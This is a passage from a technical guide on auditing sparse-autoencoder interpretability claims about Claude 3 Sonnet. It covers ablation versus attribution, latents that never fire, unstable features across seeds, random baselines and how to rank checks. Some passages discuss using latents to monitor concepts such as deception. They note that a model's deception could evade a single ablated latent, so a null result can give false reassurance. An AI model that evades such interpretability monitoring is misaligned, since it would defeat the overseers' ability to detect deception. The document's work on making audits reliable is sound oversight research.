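Ablation requires one run for every latent active at each token. With up to 300 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt could need 6,000 runs. Developers therefore often rank latents by gradient attribution, which estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that finds how sensitive an output is to each internal number:

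$$\text{attribution}_i=a_i\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}M$$

Here *M* is the output of interest, usually the difference between two logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). The formula estimates how much *M* would fall without the latent, assuming *M* changes linearly with the latent's activation.

Templeton and colleagues compared attribution with ablation on two prompts. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and *M* was the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Albany". The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the top ten by ablation, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The Lakers latent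 was only the 70th most active. Across the two prompts, ablation effects correlated at about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation.

When the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This suggests that the first result reflected steps towards the answer and not just the general subject. However, the researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

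The developer ablated every active latent on these two prompts, so the comparison is complete. Elsewhere, the developer often used attribution to choose which latents to ablate, which would have missed any latent with a low attribution but a large real effect.

Evidence from open models suggests that gradients can predict the effects of small changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested four pairs of models and dictionaries. When removing a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A probe that used only correlations was right in 17% to 35%, partly because it read only the last token and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. When the researchers steered latents at five times their maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

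A gradient can badly underestimate an effect when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the correct one leads by 6 logits, and one latent provides the whole lead. The correct token has a probability of 99.75%, so a small change in the lead barely affects it, and gradient attribution predicts that removing the latent would lower the log-probability by 0.015. Removing it would actually cut the probability to 50% and lower the log-probability by 0.69, about 47 times as much. Measuring the logit difference avoids this particular failure, but attention blocks can level off in a similar way.

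*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) offers a warning score for such cases. The score is the size of the approximation's next term, which accounts for curvature, divided by the size of the attribution. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The example above scores about 3. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.059, so the auditor would do better to run the real ablation.

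To check a developer's ranking, the auditor has to ablate latents from all parts of it. For a prompt with 6,000 candidates, the auditor might ablate the top 50, a random 100 of the next 450 and a random 150 of the remaining 5,500. The auditor compares predicted and real effects within each band, since a few very large effects can produce a high correlation overall. If none of the 150 has a large effect, probably fewer than 2% of the latents in that band do. That could still be about 110 latents, so the auditor should repeat the check on more prompts.

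### Latents that match a concept but never fire

In a July 2026 audit, Bal used ablation to test the common shortcut of assuming that a dictionary has recovered a concept if one of its decoder directions closely matches the concept's direction. The main results come from a toy model that represents 22 concepts in eight dimensions, where the true directions are known. Bal compared an excellent dictionary with a deliberately degraded one.

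The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features had no causal effect in the degraded dictionary, compared with 9% in the excellent one. The 77% needs correcting because it is 17 of all 22 best matches, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as meeting its own standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.90. In a later rerun with fixed random settings, 18 matches in the degraded dictionary met the standard, and three of those (17%) had no effect. In the excellent dictionary, two of 22 (9%) again had no effect. With so few cases, the difference between 17% and 9% could easily be chance.

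The ablations had no effect because the latents never fired when their concept was present. In both cases in the excellent dictionary, this happened because the model stored two concepts as opposite ends of one direction and the dictionary gave them a single latent. Since a latent can't be negative on its own, it fired for one concept and not for the other. Steering still worked in both cases because the auditor can clamp a latent to a negative value. Such a latent would be useless for monitoring the second concept but could still be used to control it.

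Bal also tested a public GPT-2 dictionary using 83 concepts and a lower standard of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never fired. That result is compatible with a true rate of silent latents anywhere from 3% to 51%. This problem is less likely to affect Anthropic's showcase labels, because they describe text on which the latents do fire. The problem matters more when a developer finds a latent by comparing directions. An auditor who ran the sensitivity test described earlier would find it before any ablation.

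### Massive activations

A large ablation effect can also mislead an auditor, because the latent may not reappear when the dictionary is retrained from another random starting point. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of ten open models by how much the loss rose when they removed each one, then looked for latents with similar decoder directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in dictionaries trained from other random starting points. In five of the models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

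Most of the problem came from about 1% of live latents, between 38 and 106 per model, which accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of total ablation importance. Together, these latents reconstruct the single direction that massive activations dominate, and a dictionary can do this in infinitely many ways.

Suppose an activation is 100 along this direction and zero along another. One latent pointing straight along the large direction could rebuild it. So could two latents that each point 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides:

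| | Large direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|
| First latent's contribution | 50 | 86.6 |
| Second latent's contribution | 50 | −86.6 |
| Sum | 100 | 0 |

Subtracting the first latent's contribution leaves 50 along the large direction and −86.6 along the other, where the activation was previously zero. Later layers then receive a strong false signal. This does damage, but it does not mean that the model was using a concept stored in that latent. A second training run could produce a different pair of latents with a different second direction, in which case the first latent would not recur.

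To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the large direction. This caused 71% to 107% of the original damage across nine models. An ordinary latent lies almost entirely outside the large direction and would also score near 100%, so this test alone can't expose a false result. The auditor also needs to know how closely each latent aligns with the large direction.

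To separate real importance from this effect, the auditor can drop every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the large direction, then rank the rest. When the researchers did this, they excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred in other runs. The new rankings were also more useful. When the researchers picked five latents from the top 50 to switch a verb between "is" and "are", success rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, though only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The cut-off may exclude a few latents that matter for other reasons, so the auditor should report both rankings.

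The replacement value also affects which latents come out on top. The table gives the share of the top 50 that recurred in another run when the ranking included every latent:

| Measure of importance | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5.5% | 6% | 6% | 92% |
| Set to average | 4% | 2% | 6% | 95% |
| Resampled at every token | 4% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |
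| Resampled only where the latent fires | 83% | 27.5% | 52% | 92.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 12.5% | 6% | 0% | 16% |

Resampling only where the latent fires helps a lot in some models, probably because the new value is close to the old one, which preserves most of the cancellation. Gradient rankings don't avoid the problem, and in Gemma-2-9B they recur far less than ablation rankings. Latents with similar decoder directions don't necessarily have similar effects, a separate issue that *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines.

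The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are probably less vulnerable. Their L1 penalty penalizes the pair in the example more heavily than a single aligned latent, because the pair needs a total strength of 200 and the single latent needs 100. Delisle and Tan tested dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty in eight models, and 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in every model. An auditor should still check the alignment of any latent with a surprisingly large effect, since the check takes almost no compute.

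### Compensation and group ablation

Removing a latent can also have too small an effect. Researchers have often seen other parts of a model appear to compensate for a removed part, which they call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these other parts were already at work before the removal. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Of 81 later directions they tested, 52 were counterweights, which opposed those neurons and did so proportionally less as the researchers reduced the neurons' signal. If a neuron adds 3 to a logit difference and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response, removing the neuron lowers the difference by only 2. The study covers neurons and attention heads, but nothing in the argument seems to exclude latents.

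Dictionaries also complicate ablation by spreading one concept over several latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes how a dictionary can split a direction such as colour into latents that each fire only in certain contexts, so removing one leaves the others in place. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. If any one of three latents is enough to produce an answer, removing each in turn will show no effect, even though the model depends on the group.

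The auditor can test for this by removing a whole group *S* at once:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

Removing enough latents will damage almost any behaviour, so an auditor needs to compare the effect of removing a group with the effect of removing matched random groups. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses random groups with the same number of latents. Matching the number isn't enough in a very large dictionary. Nine latents drawn at random from the 11.7 million live ones in the 34M dictionary would include an active one on only about 1 token in 4,000, so removing them would almost never do anything. The control latents also have to fire about as often and as strongly on the test prompts as those in the group being tested, and their combined contribution should be about the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block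 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) matches contribution size in this way for whole blocks of a vision model.

Hoang and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4% by removing nine latents. When they instead removed random groups of latents, matched on how often and how strongly they fired, accuracy was still 93.6%.

The developer should name the group of latents to ablate before the test. If it can't, the auditor can choose latents by attribution on half of the prompts and ablate them on the other half. Removing the top one, two, four, eight and 16 latents shows whether the effect builds up gradually or appears only once the last latent that can substitute for the others is gone. Adding up single-latent estimates can't replace these runs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the error in predicting how ablation changes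 the next layer's latents rose from 0.287 with two latents removed to 0.458 with 16. Groups can also have effects that no label predicts, as the garbled recipes in the steering experiments showed.

### What a null result refutes

| Result | What it refutes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The latent never fires on the test prompts | That the latent takes part in the behaviour on these prompts | The model uses it on other prompts |
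| Removing the latent does nothing, but removing its group does far more than matched groups | That the model needs this particular latent | The latent is one of several that do the same job |
| Neither the latent nor its group has more effect than the controls | That the model depends on these latents for the behaviour on these prompts | Steering them works, or the model relies on something outside the group |

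A null result refutes a claim only if the test could have detected the claimed effect. Suppose the developer agreed that removing the code-error latent should raise the share of bugs the model misses by at least 20 percentage points. If the auditor measures an increase of 1 point with a 95% interval from −4 to 6, the result refutes that prediction. If the interval instead runs from −25 to 27, it still includes increases of 20 points or more, so the auditor needs to test more prompts.

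If the auditor keeps the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, information about bugs could survive there. Later layers could also recompute the concept from other tokens. To check the first possibility, the auditor can train a probe for the concept on activations with the group removed. If the probe still detects bugs in new snippets, the information is still there, though the model may not be using it.

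A null ablation would contradict Templeton and colleagues' account of the Kobe Bryant prompt, where they report ablation effects directly, but not most of their causal claims, which rest on steering. Developers could also misuse a null result as reassurance. If removing a deception latent leaves a model's answers unchanged, the model may have been honest, or its deception may have relied on other latents.

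## Training comparison dictionaries: random baselines and new seeds

The checks so far examine only the developer's dictionary. An auditor who confirms its scores, labels and effects still won't know whether a dictionary that had learned very little would score as well, or whether another training run would find the same features. To answer either question, the auditor has to train new dictionaries on the same model.

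### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three baselines, each of which keeps one part random:

- *Frozen decoder*: every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns as usual.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. After every training step, the code pulls back any direction that has moved further.
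- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights stay random, so training sets only each latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

The best baseline on each score came close to the full dictionary: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single baseline did this well on all four scores. The table gives the scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. The figures in brackets are each baseline's gain over a score that indicates no value, as a share of the full dictionary's gain.

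| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 (92%) | 0.659 (72%) | 0.728 (104%) |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 (67%) | 0.692 (87%) | 0.554 (25%) |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 (56%) | 0.638 (62%) | 0.641 (64%) |

A useless dictionary would score 0 on explained variance and 0.5 on probing, where guessing is right half the time. It would also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the RAVEL score averages two parts. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone. Measured from these baselines, the frozen decoder keeps most of the probing score but loses most of the editing score. A high score from probing with one latent is therefore poor evidence that the decoder learned anything, and a high editing score at this layer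 is better evidence.

Editing scores are much less informative to an auditor at other layers. In the middle of Llama-3-8B, a full dictionary scored 0.527, and a failed baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" full dictionaries is too strong. In their own significance tests, with three seeds each, the full dictionaries did better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

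These figures come from BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use an older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a November 2026 study of image models, tested frozen random decoders with that older design. In one of its settings, the ordinary dictionaries used 76 latents per token (L0) and left 4.5% of the variance unexplained. Those with frozen random decoders did worse on both measures, using 389 latents per token and leaving 10.7% unexplained. An auditor therefore has to adjust the L1 penalty until both kinds of dictionary have the same L0 before comparing anything else.

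### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Much of the headline result depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. If **r** is the random start and **u** is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

Training chooses **u**, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting direction. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries have 73,728 latents. Before training, the nearest of that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept. After the permitted turn, its cosine could reach about 0.67.

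Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below one in 10³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but a soft-frozen direction could still have a large learned component. When they allowed directions to turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95), the dictionary explained 69% of the variance, compared with 43% for directions frozen at the same kind of random start. The turn closed 62% of the gap between the frozen and the fully trained dictionary.

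They chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary train. After a tenth of its training, it explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and its directions had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. A soft-frozen dictionary is therefore probably more like one that stopped training early than a random one. Its results still suggest that a high score isn't a sign of finished learning, but an auditor who wants a baseline that learned little should use the strictly frozen versions.

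Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, which alone determines where a latent fires. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on where latents fire and how strongly, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for them. It did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, while the full dictionary averaged 0.90.

### Recovering directions that the researchers know

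Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, adding up about 20 directions for each activation. They trained dictionaries of four designs, all with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

In the more realistic version, some directions occur thousands of times as often as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The variance score could still be so high because nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, and the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all firings in this test.

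Uneven frequencies were only part of the problem. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore exceed the 65% bound that Templeton and colleagues report without finding the model's concepts. The test doesn't show whether this happened with Claude 3 Sonnet. It didn't include the ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and its directions occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

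### Dictionaries trained on random models

Another baseline is a dictionary trained as usual on a randomised language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each dictionary and tried to recognise where they fired. For the larger Pythia models, its scores were about as good with random weights as with trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each word a new random starting vector every time it occurred.

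A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a dictionary can learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe. Latents from random models tended to fire on fewer distinct tokens than those from trained models. The variety of tokens grew in later layers only in trained models.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter summarised early replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the automated scoring method partly explained them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds can distinguish normal GPT-2 from a randomly initialised copy. Many latents recurred across seeds in the normal model, but few did in the random one, even though the random model's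 latents could still get high automated scores.

To use this baseline on Claude 3 Sonnet, an auditor would need permission to make a randomised copy. Only scores that don't depend on the model's predictions could be compared between the original and the copy, because a random model predicts nothing useful. A high score on the copy would weaken the claim that interpretable latents reflect what the model learned. It would barely weaken the Golden Gate Bridge claim, since a random network presumably can't connect the bridge's names in different languages.

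### Matching latents between two runs

Latent numbers are arbitrary, so the auditor has to work out which latents in two dictionaries correspond. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}$$

Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. With 8,192-dimensional activations, the closest of a million random directions to a given latent would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05. Some studies match each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary, while others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A stricter rule also requires the encoder weights to match, because two latents can write the same direction but fire on different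 tokens.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared training runs that differed only in the random seed. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. The result held across several layers, three models and two datasets. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. They also found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

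Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, with the training data in the same order each time. They counted a latent as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and as unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. For ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty and similar sparsity, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, although these dictionaries explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). This is encouraging for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which also use ReLU and an L1 penalty, but GPT-2 and its dictionaries are much smaller.

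The unstable latents fired less often and were less important. Removing a set of stable latents damaged reconstruction and predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The main exception is probably the small group of latents that rebuild massive activations, which can rank as very important without recurring. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone, so an auditor with a single dictionary could roughly guess which latents are stable.

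Together, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region differently. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### How much training data matching needs

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares briefly trained dictionaries with ones trained on 500 million tokens. It uses the strict rule, under which encoder and decoder matching must pick the same latent and both similarities must exceed 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

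| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Loss recovered was close to its final value after 5 million tokens, when almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched. So an auditor who reproduces a reconstruction score with a new dictionary learns almost nothing about whether that dictionary contains the same latents as the developer's.

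Weaker matches can be meaningless. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a latent described as medical vocabulary with one described as mathematical expressions and code. The percentages may also overstate the agreement between dictionaries, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs in the study have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely otherwise. The table also omits the overlap between two full runs with different seeds, which an auditor would need as a ceiling to judge whether 28.9% is low.

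### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Matching latents by their weights does not test the causal claims, which are about the latents' effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether matched latents have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study removed a latent, separately removed its match from another run's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

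Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary's size. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second dictionary had a frozen random decoder, so the passes weren't accidental. But in the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7.

A cheaper calculation at the edited layer predicted the outcome well:

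$$\text{layer error}=1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here *c* is the similarity of the decoder directions, *ρ* is the similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and *r* is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. A pair with an error of 0.25 or less is predicted to pass. With *r* at 1 and *c* at 0.95, the error is 0.20 for two latents that fire in nearly the same places (*ρ* = 0.95), so they are predicted to pass, but it rises to 0.86 if they often fire in different places (*ρ* = 0.6), so they are predicted to fail. The rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. An auditor could use it to screen thousands of pairs and run real ablations only on the features that matter, though nobody seems to have tested it on a language model.

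If a latent has no match, a developer might argue that several latents in the new dictionary together make the same contribution. The same study tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the new dictionary's latents to the old latent's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, and the weighted sum produced a good match for at most 11 of them. The argument can still be right in a particular case, but the developer would have to demonstrate it.

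Causal results can also vary with the training seed alone. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries on a model of astronomical images. All 15 had more effect than a random direction of equal size, which is good evidence that they had learned something, but 13 did worse than a simple difference of means. Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a developer who used a single seed could have reported either a success or a failure.

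### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that models have a fixed set of basic features for dictionaries to find. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a long list. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with *m* latents recovers every feature *i* that is common enough:

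$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

The features are ordered by frequency, *p* is how often each occurs, and *C* is a constant. The sum covers all features except the *m* most common. It shrinks as dictionaries grow, so larger dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fell off as the power 1.5 of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number would grow only as the cube root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring the constant, that is about 100 features for a million latents and about 320 for 34 million. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered far more in simulations, and they tested the theory's predictions on two real models that turn whole texts into vectors:

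- About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 latents.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, mostly shared none and never more than 15%.
- Some general latents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, where narrower ones replaced them, and returned in larger ones. One example was a latent for text beginning with "a". The dip vanished when the researchers let smaller dictionaries use more latents at once.

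These results conflict with the seed studies less than they seem to. Gerasimov and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that common features were more likely to recur, so the disagreement is mostly about rare ones. The 70% figure also comes from an easy case, a dictionary of 4,096 latents for vectors with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, which is at most 1.33 latents per dimension. Anthropic's smallest dictionary would have 128 latents per dimension if Sonnet's activations had 8,192 dimensions. Many safety-relevant concepts are also rare in ordinary text, and the theory's guarantees are weakest for rare concepts.

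### Seven of 22 safety features

A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, checks whether features recur between two of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. It takes 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic listed for the 1M dictionary and looks for counterparts among those listed for the 34M dictionary. It finds counterparts for seven, including a feature for biological weapons, but none for the other 15, which include features for phishing, betrayal and secret surveillance.

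The count could be too high or too low because it compares published descriptions rather than decoder directions. Some of the seven matches are loose, such as the pairing of "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with people deceiving others. A commenter objected that Anthropic's lists are probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full 34M dictionary would find some of the missing features. The author agreed that this was plausible.

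An auditor with access to both dictionaries could quickly check whether the larger one still represents the features of the 22 latents. The auditor would compare each of the 22 decoder directions with all 33.5 million in the larger dictionary, which takes one GPU less than a second of arithmetic once the weights are in memory. For any latent without a match, the auditor would run the passages on which it fires through the larger dictionary. If several narrower latents fire on those passages instead, the larger dictionary has split the feature rather than lost it.

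### Which claims instability damages

Instability between training runs most undermines claims that a model lacks a concept. Suppose 75% of runs produce a latent for a certain kind of deception that the model represents. A developer who searched a single dictionary would fail to find the latent a quarter of the time, and would be wrong to report that the model had no such concept. Three independent runs would all lack the latent only about 2% of the time, so an absence is more convincing when several runs agree. Agreement doesn't help if the concept is too rare for any run to give it a latent, and a trained probe would then be the better test.

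If two equally good runs share only 30% of their latents, neither dictionary can be a complete list of the model's features. Feature counts are also unreliable. If one run yields 12 features for deception, another might divide the same region into eight or 20.

A claim that a particular latent in a particular dictionary has a particular effect doesn't depend on whether other training runs find the same latent. If no other run ever produced latent 31164353, that wouldn't change whether clamping it to ten times its maximum makes Claude 3 Sonnet call itself the Golden Gate Bridge. The same is true of specificity and sensitivity, which the auditor measures on the latent itself. But a developer can't conclude from one dictionary that the latent is a natural unit of the model, or that dictionaries in general steer as well as this one.

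### Making dictionaries more stable

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the dictionary's weights. In TopK dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M, the share of living latents that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At the sparsity Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most 330 to about 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the dictionary's smaller effective size, but they didn't check this by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

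They report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. The 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled latents, which had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Both methods could improve future dictionaries, but neither can increase the reliability of one that Anthropic trained in 2024.

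### A reduced protocol

Few auditors could retrain the 34M dictionary, but smaller ones can answer part of both questions.

1. The auditor asks for the developer's training code and any small dictionaries it still has. Templeton and colleagues trained several sizes to fit their scaling law, so some may already exist.
2. The auditor trains seven dictionaries of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens: three ordinary ones with different seeds, a fourth on different text, and one for each of the three baselines. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU per dictionary of similar size, and Sonnet's longer activations might triple that.
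3. The auditor adjusts each baseline's sparsity penalty until its L0 matches that of the ordinary dictionaries.
4. The auditor scores every dictionary with the tests used on the developer's own, including blind ratings and steering, and works out how much of the full dictionary's lead each baseline achieves on each score.
5. The auditor matches the ordinary dictionaries with one another, reports the shared percentage separately for rare and common latents, and calculates the layer error for the matched pairs.

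The auditor should define failure in the audit plan beforehand. One reasonable rule is to reject a score as evidence of learning if a strictly frozen baseline achieves at least 80% of the full dictionary's lead. By that rule, the probing score in the Gemma-2-2B results would fail and explained variance would pass.

The 34M dictionary has 512 times as many latents as these, which limits what the auditor can conclude from them. A dictionary of 65,536 latents may well have none for the Golden Gate Bridge, which would not be evidence against the published dictionary. Stability could rise or fall with size, and the auditor can't safely extend a trend from two small sizes to a dictionary hundreds of times larger. Frozen baselines may also improve as they grow, because with more random directions, some will lie closer to any given activation. If the budget allows one larger run, a new 1M dictionary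 would be the most useful, since the auditor could match it directly with Anthropic's.

Three seeds are enough to estimate the average overlap in a dictionary, because the average covers tens of thousands of latents, but they give little information about any one latent. For example, a latent that recurs in half of all runs will still appear in both of the other dictionaries a quarter of the time.

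## Ordering the checks by cost and by what they can refute

Running every check on every published feature would take longer than most access agreements last, so the auditor has to choose which to run. A sensible order starts with checks that take little work and whose results could change the verdict on a claim or make later checks pointless. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how strongly each check's result bears on the claim and how much work the check takes.

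### The decisiveness ratio

A passed check supports a claim only to the extent that a false claim would have failed it:

$$\text{decisiveness}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The odds someone should give the claim after a pass are the odds they gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column is for someone who started at 50%.

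| Check | Claim | Passes if true | Passes if false | Ratio | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute explained variance | The developer reported the score correctly | 98% | 2% | 49 | 98% |
| Recompute explained variance | The latents match the model's own concepts | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Repeat one published steering prompt | The latent controls the labelled behaviour | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
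| Steer on new prompts with matched controls | The latent controls the labelled behaviour | 85% | 5% | 17 | 94% |

The top two rows describe the same measurement. It provides strong evidence against misreporting but almost none about whether the dictionary found the right concepts. A dictionary can rebuild activations well without finding the right directions, as happened in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

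The ratio for a failure is the probability of failing if the claim is false divided by the probability of failing if it is true. For steering with matched controls, that is 95% over 15%, or about 6, so a failure lowers a belief of 50% to about 14%. A high ratio for passes doesn't guarantee that a check is informative. If true claims passed a check 10% of the time and false ones 0.1% of the time, a pass would have a ratio of 100, but the check would nearly always fail and barely change the auditor's belief.

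An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios from several checks only if the checks don't share a source of error. For example, two steering tests that rely on the same mistaken value for a latent's maximum activation should count as little more than one test.

### What the computing costs

As a stand-in for Claude 3 Sonnet, take an assumed model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and has activations of 8,192 numbers. The dictionary has 33.6 million latents, and the auditor runs one million tokens. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

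- The model needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.
- Encoding needs 2 × 8,192 × 33.6 million × 10⁶, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷.
- Decoding 300 active latents per token needs only about 5 × 10¹². Code that also multiplies all the zeros would need another 5.5 × 10¹⁷.

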